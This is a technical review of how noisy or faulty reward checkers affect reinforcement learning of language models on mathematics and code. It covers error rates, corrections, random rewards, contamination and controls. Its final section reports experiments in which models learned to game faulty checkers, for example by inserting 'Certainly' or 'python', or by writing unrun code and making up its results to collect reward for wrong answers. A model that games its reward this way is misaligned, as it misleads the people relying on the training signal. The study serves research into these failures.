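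Language models used as judges more often accept wrong answers, though not always. The table gives error rates from the survey by Gupta and Joshi and the J calculated from those rates.

| Checker | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge, on MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

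The judge in the second row accepts 84 percent of right answers and 34 percent of wrong ones. A right answer is therefore more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, even if the policy is right only 20 percent of the time and 62 percent of the rewards go to wrong answers.

A checker's error rates can also change with the policy. One checker that works without an answer key marked 68 percent of weak models' wrong answers as wrong, but only 17 percent of strong models' wrong answers.

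### Slower learning or learning in the wrong direction

In "Rate or Fate?", Rad and colleagues worked out how random errors affect the whole course of GRPO training. Take a single question and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The average mark is then

q = (1 − FN) − J · p

and the standard deviation of the marks is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ. The group of eight above fits this formula, because J is 0.5 and σ is 0.43, which gives 1.15. The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

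dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when right and wrong answers are equally common. It appears once because the policy needs examples of both to compare, and again because a given change in the network's parameters moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, hold steady if it is zero and take over if it is negative. The title refers to the finding that, when J is positive, the checker's errors affect the rate of learning but not the policy's eventual fate.

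When the policy is wrong 80 percent of the time, σ is 0.50 and J/σ is 1.01 for the judge with a J of 0.50. With a perfect checker, σ is 0.40 and J/σ is 2.5. The policy still improves with the judge, but at about 40 percent of the speed it would with a perfect checker.

The equation also implies that a policy that never gives a right answer stays at p = 1 even if the checker makes no mistakes, because training cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs. A related calculation groups right answers by method. If a policy solves a problem by algebra 30 percent of the time and by geometry 20 percent, a positive J eventually leaves only algebra, because the more common method gets more updates, which make it more common still.

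Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems, treating unit test results as the truth and flipping them at random at chosen error rates. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the 594 test problems on its first attempt.

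| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of every change matched the sign of J, and the run at J = 0 barely changed. But no noisy run caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues take no position on whether longer training would have let them do so. So the experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the final result.

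The collapse at J = −0.1 is also faster than the equation predicts. With the model wrong 87 percent of the time, the predicted speed is about an eighth of that for the run with J = 0.3 and only false negatives. But that run gained 3 points, while the run at J = −0.1 lost nearly all its accuracy. This is possibly because a deteriorating model writes longer answers, which exceed the length limit and automatically get a 0. Those extra rejections would lower J further.

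### Why false positives cost more at the same J

The two runs at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues link this gap to their results for late training, where the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them. But those results favour the checker that makes only false positives, and that checker did worse in the experiment.

A better explanation follows from the equation. On a question that the model gets wrong 87 percent of the time, a checker with only false negatives gives very few rewards, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.55. A checker with only false positives accepts 74 percent of all answers, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68, which makes learning less than half as fast. When errors are random, false positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do on hard questions, but the order reverses once the model is right more than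 half the time.

### A penalty turns delay into permanent loss

If the developer adds a KL penalty, training in the analysis by Rad and colleagues settles where the penalty balances the reward:

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − k · (J/σ) · p(1 − p)

p₀ is the share of wrong answers under the reference policy, and k is larger when the learning rate is higher or the penalty is weaker. Suppose the reference policy is wrong half the time and k is 10. The policy then settles at 7 percent wrong answers with a perfect checker, and at 14 percent with a checker that has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2. Training for longer doesn't help, because the weaker signal balances the penalty sooner. If J is negative, the penalty prevents total collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than it began.

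A fixed training budget has a similar effect in practice, since a model that learns more slowly has improved less by the time training ends. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Their training lacked clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO normally place on each update, and a short run with clipping restored recovered about 6 points. Some of the loss may therefore have come from the training method rather than the flips.

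### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to correct for known error rates. The backward correction is the two-level surrogate reward from the control experiments:

r̂ = (r̃ − FP) / J

The forward correction leaves the reward alone and multiplies each answer's gradient, ∇ log π, by a weight:

w = FN if the checker accepts the answer

w = FN − 1 if the checker rejects it

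It needs only the false negative rate. In their main experiment, FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.2, so J is 0.7.

| | Answer accepted | Answer rejected | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward weight | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction restores the true average rewards. The forward correction gives right answers an average weight of zero and makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. It also never divides by J, so it avoids the large values that the backward correction produces when J is small.

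Like the surrogate reward in the control experiments, both methods only shift and rescale the observed reward. The forward weight, for example, is the observed reward minus 0.8. Shifting and rescaling don't change the average direction of the update, so that direction is already correct with the uncorrected reward.

### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

Correcting the rewards has no effect if they then go through GRPO's usual calculation. Suppose a correction turns each reward r̃ into a · r̃ + b, with a above zero. The group's average becomes a times the old average plus b, so subtracting it removes b and leaves every difference from the average a times as large. The standard deviation is also a times as large, so dividing by it removes a.

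In the earlier group, where the checker accepted two of eight answers, the backward correction gives those two a reward of 1.29 and the other six −0.14. The average reward is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.62. The accepted answers get an advantage of (1.29 − 0.21) / 0.62 = 1.73, the same as before.

The same is true of any correction that replaces the two marks with two other numbers and keeps the higher mark higher, because this is a linear rescaling, which the normalisation removes. A correction can only have an effect if it bypasses the normalisation or uses something besides the mark, such as the question or the wording of the answer.

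In the current version of their paper, Cai and colleagues bypass it. The backward method subtracts the average of the other answers in the group and divides by a fixed or slowly changing scale. The forward method uses its weights as they are, without subtracting a group average. When the checker rejects all eight answers, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from them, but the forward weights make all eight less probable. A gain over GRPO could therefore come from how the forward method handles such groups rather than from its use of the error rate.

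### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. They report that, when rewards were randomly flipped at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. The forward method was more stable, and its results hardly changed when they gave it false negative rates from 0.1 to 0.3. This makes the method easier for developers to use, but it also suggests that knowing the exact rate contributes little to the gain.

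For a test with natural errors, they used a rule-based checker and estimated its false negative rate during training. A small language model called TinyV reviews a random tenth of the rejected answers. If the checker accepts 300 answers and TinyV overturns 10 of the rejections it reviews, the estimated total is 100 wrongful rejections. The estimated false negative rate is then 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25, assuming every accepted answer is correct. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

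| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model judge | Rules with appeals to TinyV | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

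The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule-based checker. When each model had eight attempts at a problem, the correction helped two of the four models and made the other two slightly worse. Appeals without the correction lowered the scores of three models, possibly because TinyV accepted some wrong answers. The judge did worse than the rules every time, which is consistent with its lower J in the survey's figures.

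In another experiment, the checker's errors depended on the format of the answer. The false positive rate was 0.2 for every format, but the false negative rate was 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for answers in a risky one, such as a decimal. The same answer to the same question always got the same mark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 20.3 percent of the problems before training and 17.6 percent after uncorrected training. It solved 31.2 percent after training with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward correction.

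The uncorrected result is surprisingly bad. J was 0.75 for one format and 0.35 for the other, so the model should have improved, if slowly. In another comparison, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, uncorrected noisy training also hurt general ability. The model's score fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 28.4 to 19.4 percent on GPQA. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score about 25 percent, so the model may have stopped giving answers in a usable form rather than forgotten the science. Both corrections prevented these losses. But if something other than a weaker signal caused the losses, such as unstable updates, a method that only stabilized training might have prevented them too.

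### Studies that found high tolerance

Lv and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models can learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped all the marks on randomly chosen questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions earned a reward. With 40 percent of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent when none were flipped. With half the questions flipped, the model learned nothing, as expected at J = 0.

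On a flipped question J is −1, yet the model still learned to solve such problems. It can do so because questions share methods. A step that leads to the right answer on one question also helps on others, and it earns a reward on 60 percent of them. However, the starting score of 4.82 percent makes the recovery look more impressive than it is. A competent model that scores so low probably isn't giving its answers in the expected format, and even a poor signal may be enough to teach it the format.

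Plesner and colleagues (2026) argued that an imperfect checker is good enough for code. When they flipped every mark in up to 15 percent of groups, the best test reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10 percent of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. If J were all that mattered, the group flips should have done more harm, because J was 0.7 with them and 0.8 with the individual flips. Normalisation may explain the difference. In a group of eight right answers, flipping every mark leaves all the advantages at zero, whereas flipping one gives that answer the advantage of −2.65 calculated earlier.

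Not all models have this tolerance. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent of questions flipped, although J was 0.4.

### Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the idea that RLVR tolerates bad data. It starts with a dataset from Shao and colleagues (2025) whose answer keys were supposed to be all wrong, because they were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. Yet the model trained on these keys had scored within 5 points of the same model trained on correct ones.

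Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They therefore cleaned the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A rule-based checker compared the supposedly wrong key with that list.
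3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the rules had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of the results by hand and improved GPT-5's instructions until a fresh sample contained no mistakes.

This removed 16.4 percent of the keys and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. The model trained on these problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AIME and the AMC. It did no better than a model that was rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box. Training with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys was even worse, and lowered the model's scores by 6.7 to 27.8 points from where they started.

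With a mixture of right and wrong answer keys, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, and there was no threshold below which wrong keys did no harm. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Their training records show overfitting to the supervisor. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward on wrong keys as on correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its accuracy peaked after about 200 of the 600 updates and then declined. It also explored less. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model did, by up to 6.1 points.

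### How the two kinds of noise differ

Random flips and wrong answer keys reward different answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. The model answers 12 in 40 percent of its attempts, repeats one mistake that gives 18 in another 30 percent, and gives various other wrong answers in the rest. The table shows the average reward over many questions like this one.

| | Right answer | The model's usual mistake | Other wrong answers | J |
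|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keys correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marks flipped on 40% of questions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40% of keys give the usual mistake | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Random flips are equally likely to reward any wrong answer, so they teach no particular wrong method. The wrong answer keys reward the specific mistake the model already makes. If that mistake comes from a bad habit, such as forgetting to exclude a case, every reward for it strengthens the habit on other questions too. Zhu and Kang add that random flips are a poor model of real checkers, which usually give the same answer the same mark every time.

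Gupta and Joshi resolve the dispute along these lines, by treating the studies as experiments on different kinds of noise. They are right about that difference, but the measured losses are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, and Zhu and Kang report a loss of just over 3 points on the same benchmark with half the answer keys wrong. The papers differ in emphasis, one on how much of the gain survives and the other on how much is missing. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods also differ. Still, J is higher for wrong keys than for flips at the same percentage, and there is no sign that wrong keys do more damage at moderate rates.

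The more important difference is that knowing the error rates does not help when answer keys are wrong. The reward needs no correction on a question with a correct key, but if the key gives the model's usual mistake, that mistake earns a reward and right answers never do, so J is negative. A single correction for the whole dataset cannot work for both kinds of question, and the marks do not show which questions have wrong keys.

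Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO with half the answer keys wrong, including the forward correction with the true noise rate. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO on clean data. The forward correction may also have made little difference for a simpler reason. Zhu and Kang list GRPO's advantage calculation in the settings for all the methods. If the forward weights went through the usual group normalisation, they cancelled out, and the experiment compared GRPO with itself.

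### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's last experiment used mistakes that people had made. In Text2SQL tasks, a model translates a question into an SQL database query, and the checker compares the query's result with that of a reference query. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection, and corrected them by hand, with one researcher proposing each change and another verifying it. They found errors in 372 examples (62 percent).

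They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected examples, and tested them on questions whose errors other people had already fixed. Models trained on the original examples had accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently improve accuracy, and models trained with it were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected examples.

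So wrong references can do harm even when they don't come from the model's own answers. The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because correcting the examples both removed 372 misleading references and added 372 good ones. Training on only the 228 examples that were right from the start would separate the effect of the errors from the effect of having fewer good examples. If that smaller set did nearly as well as the corrected one, a developer could delete doubtful examples, which is much less work than repairing them.

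## Gains from random rewards in mathematics training

A checker that accepts half of all answers at random has a J of 0, and when Rad and colleagues trained a model with such a checker, it barely improved. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, also used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The model's score on the MATH-500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

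If a model can improve this much from random rewards, then good performance in any study of noisy rewards does not show that the model learned from the correct rewards among them.

### The rewards and the models

The experimenters trained with GRPO for 300 steps, without a KL penalty, and changed only the reward. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| Reward | Which answers earn a 1 | Gain in points |
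|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer marked as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put anything in the required box | 13.8 |

Two things help explain the gain from incorrect rewards. The grader has to be able to read an answer to match it to any answer key, so this reward also trains the model to use the right format. Zhu and Kang also later found that some of the supposedly incorrect keys were correct. Neither explanation applies to random rewards.

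Randomly rewarding 70, 50, 30 or even 0.1 percent of answers eventually raised the score by a similar amount, 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none left it unchanged. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, so at 0.1 percent only about one question in 63 had any rewarded answer, and the other questions produced no update.

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards only after about 100 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama models and OLMo2, whose training data is public, usually stayed flat or got worse with random, incorrect or format rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that need few or no correct answers, which also worked on Qwen models but seldom on others.

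### Why random rewards should cancel out

Let Aᵢ be the advantage of answer yᵢ in a group of G answers. If the marks are independent of the answers, the expected policy gradient is zero:

Σᵢ Aᵢ = 0, because GRPO subtracts the group's average mark

E[Aᵢ] = 0, because random marks treat all G answers alike

E[Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)] = E[Aᵢ] · E[∇ log π(yᵢ)] = 0, because the marks are independent of the answers

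When rewards are random and the policy is right 70 percent of the time, 70 percent of the rewarded answers are right, but so are 70 percent of the answers the policy learns to avoid. The high share of right answers among those rewarded therefore does not explain why random rewards help.

The random answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments are a different case, because the reward still depended on the answer and favoured whole numbers.

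Even though the average update is zero, each batch moves the policy in a random direction, so a single run can improve by luck. A reliable gain has to come from a part of the algorithm that these three lines leave out, or from a test that measures something besides mathematical ability.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

The part left out is clipping, which limits each update. GRPO can use one batch of answers for several updates. For each token (a word or part of a word), it divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the batch. In these experiments, the limits on this ratio were 0.8 and 1.2. A rewarded token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a penalised token stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8.

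With random rewards, the updates from rewarded and penalised tokens cancel out while a token's probability stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its starting value. Above that range, only the penalised tokens still count, and they lower the probability. Below it, only the rewarded tokens count, and they raise it. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can't pass the upper limit, because it would have to reach 1.02, so clipping can only raise its probability. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

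Before training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and had to predict its output. It got 60.9 percent of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If accuracy had not changed for either kind of answer, this increase alone would have raised the score to 59.5 percent, which accounts for about half of the gain.

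A test without any training supports the idea that code helps. When the experimenters made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. This could explain why random rewards help so few models, since strengthening a habit raises a model's score only if the habit helps it answer correctly.

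Code explains only part of the gains. When the experimenters gave no reward to answers that contained Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also strengthened other useful behaviors, such as not repeating text.

To test the effect of clipping, they removed it in three ways and trained for about 650 steps. The share of answers with code did not rise as it had with clipping, and accuracy did not reliably improve. But the results without clipping varied widely between runs, and some runs did well by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism for future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

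### Runs that improved without clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Performance improved in several runs without clipping, and clipping sometimes made it worse. The paper found that clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens.

They calculate that the ordinary random term in the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal. The difference in size alone doesn't establish this. Random effects largely cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of a consistent effect grows in proportion to that number. A consistent effect 17 times smaller would therefore match the random total after 17², or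 about 290, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues do find that the policy became steadily more deterministic with clipping, while its answers became more varied without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress over 20 passes, and its accuracy fluctuated like a random walk. Becoming more deterministic helps if the policy settles on right answers, but it can just as easily settle on wrong ones.

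Chen and colleagues also found a gain outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before the gradients exploded at around step 150. With clipping, it improved by a similar amount. They conclude that the gains depend on how strong the model is for the task, and that test contamination doesn't explain them. But they also report signs that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 had seen MATH-500 questions, so this result doesn't rule out contamination. The experiment also limited answers to 8,192 tokens. If that cut off some of the model's reasoning, learning to write shorter answers would have been enough to raise its score.

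Their theory of why strong models benefit measures how much of the learning signal for right answers random marks destroy. If n of the G answers in a group are right, the average loss is

n(G − n) / G

When n of the G answers in a group are right, random marks reduce the training signal by n(G − n) / G on average. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models lose less signal and fluctuate less. But perfect marks would give a signal of the same size, so random marks remove all of it on average, however strong the model is. The loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are right. The formula may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it does not explain why they improve.

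Some researchers doubt that random rewards generally produce gains. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it, and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

### Test questions the model had already seen

MATH-500 was public long before Qwen2.5, so its pretraining data may have included the questions and solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this by giving models only the first 60 percent of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 questions word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer set, LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered only 2 percent correctly.

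This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the questions, but not that random rewards work by retrieving the answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, using random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on 300 others. Because the answers had many decimal places, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

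Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced only small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long arithmetic by hand, which leaves little room for choosing a better method. Random rewards might therefore fail on them even if they could help on unseen algebra or geometry. The AIME competition provides a closer comparison because its questions have a similar style each year. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which were too recent for the model to have seen, the gains from all the rewards other than correct ones ranged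 from −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits the contamination account, but each year has only 30 questions, so a difference of 10 points amounts to three questions.

There is also some evidence that the model was not simply recalling answers. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which a memorised answer could not explain. But it stopped writing code when they retold the same problem as a different story, so it may have memorised methods for particular kinds of question.

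Wu and colleagues suggest that contamination and clipping can also work together, because memorised answers already have a high probability and clipping raises it further. If Chen and colleagues are right that the gains don't need clipping, this explanation has the same problem as the one based on clipping alone.

### Looking for retrieval inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization in the model's internal computations. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of question and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as evidence of a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

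They then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time. Signals from layers 18 to 20 still restored much of the trained model's accuracy, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that the middle layers trigger retrieval of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. They report that they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers.

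Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked, and its answer as memorised, if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a real improvement in reasoning would produce the same pattern. The experiments may therefore have located where training changed the model's answers without showing that those answers came from memory. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, the newer set, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

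The explanation for these gains is still disputed. Of two papers at the 2026 ICML conference, *Spurious Rewards* favours clipping, while the paper by Yan and colleagues favours memorised answers. Clipping, contamination and better formatting could each account for part of the gain, in proportions that may differ between models.

### Controls for claims about noisy rewards

The original model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, than without it. Most of its apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template before training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report a 19.4 percent improvement on MATH-500, presumably in percentage points, from replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one. They mention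 that meaningless placeholder text can have this effect. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting the final answer can also shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that the trained model should at least outperform the original model with a good prompt, because improving a prompt requires no training. Researchers should also score both models the same way and try several prompts. Otherwise, they may credit the training with gains that only make up for a bad prompt.

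A study of noisy rewards also needs runs with random and format-only rewards. Suppose a noisy checker produces 80 percent of the gain from correct rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That is 23.3 points, only 1.9 more than random rewards produced. Without the random-reward runs, a reader could easily credit the checker with the whole gain and conclude that training is robust to its errors. Each setting also needs several runs, because one lucky run with random rewards can look like learning.

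The models should come from different families and include some that random rewards do not help, such as the Llama and OLMo2 models in these experiments. Using only Qwen models of several sizes is not enough, because they share much of their pretraining and probably many of the same behaviors.

At least one test should consist of questions written after the model's training data ended. It should contain far more than 30 questions and resemble the older benchmark in subject and difficulty, so that a smaller gain isn't due to harder questions. A completion test like Wu and colleagues' can expose obvious memorisation in older benchmarks, but a model that fails to finish a question word for word may still have learned its solution.

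## Checker errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Unlike random rewards, which don't depend on what a model writes, a checker that accepts any wrong answer containing a certain word can teach the model a particular mistake. Egashira and colleagues added such faults one at a time to an otherwise perfect checker to find out how much damage they do.

### Planted faults in an arithmetic checker

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always work out the right answer, so the experimenters could train on a faulty reward and still measure the true one. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. The table gives the percentage of right answers to 500 fresh questions.

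| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in the usual format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
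| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the analysis of J predicts. However, "delay" understates the effect in the OLMo run, which was still 13.5 points short when training ended.

Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning. When the checker rejected right answers in the usual format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no right answer earned a reward. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but padded its answers with repeated words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

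Learning stalled when the checker accepted near-misses. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to be rewarded, so all four answers to a question usually got the same reward and the models had nothing to learn from them.

Rewarding the keyword "Certainly" led the models to open with that word and then solve the sum much as before, but rewarding "python" led them to write a short program they couldn't run and make up its result. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one model gave −33.054. The code replaced the step-by-step working that the task required. Writing code isn't always harmful, though, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on MATH-500 when it wrote Python.

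The scores of 54 to 69 percent in the table are less impressive than they look, because sampling from the untrained Qwen model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1 raises its score from 20.6 to 53.3 percent. The model that learned to write "Certainly" scores only 11 points higher than that.

J also cannot predict the collapse. These keyword checkers accept every right answer, so the false negative rate is zero and J never falls below zero. If the errors were random, accuracy would then rise or, at worst, stay the same. But these checkers reward every wrong answer that contains the keyword and no other wrong answers, so training can move the model towards answers that earn full reward and are nearly always wrong.

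### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t

A*(y) is the advantage answer y would get from an accurate checker. Suppose half of the answers to a question are right, so that right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The conditional advantage of a phrase is the average A* of the answers containing it, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if 60 percent of those answers are right and −0.2 if 40 percent are.

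They then trained OLMo with dozens of different three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

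The common phrase with a negative conditional advantage destroyed the model's accuracy. The model ended up repeating its instructions, which contain the phrase, instead of answering. A rarer phrase with about the same conditional advantage did no harm.

This would make sense if the outcome depends on whether the model learns to use the phrase before it learns to do the sums. An answer with the phrase always earns 1, while an answer without it earns 1 only if it is right, which happens about a fifth of the time at the start. Using the phrase therefore adds about 0.8 to the average reward at first, but only 0.1 once the model gets 90 percent of sums right without it. A common phrase can spread to nearly all answers before that happens, and the model's accuracy then stays at whatever level accompanies the phrase. A rare phrase takes longer to spread, and if right answers seldom contain it, rewarding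 them also makes the phrase rarer.

A positive conditional advantage has the opposite effect, because rewards for right answers help spread the phrase. This is why "add the first", though slightly rarer, did more harm than "let me verify". Once the phrase is in every answer, every answer gets the same mark and accuracy stops improving.

Gupta and Joshi say the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. But that product is negative for both the best and the worst run in the table, so it cannot predict the loss in any simple way. The experiment also tested only phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of answers before training, with one run per phrase. A phrase that appears in one answer in 10,000 might have a different effect.

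The near-miss checker was another case in which a rarer error did more harm. When it accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided error may teach a model to overshoot or undershoot, whereas errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

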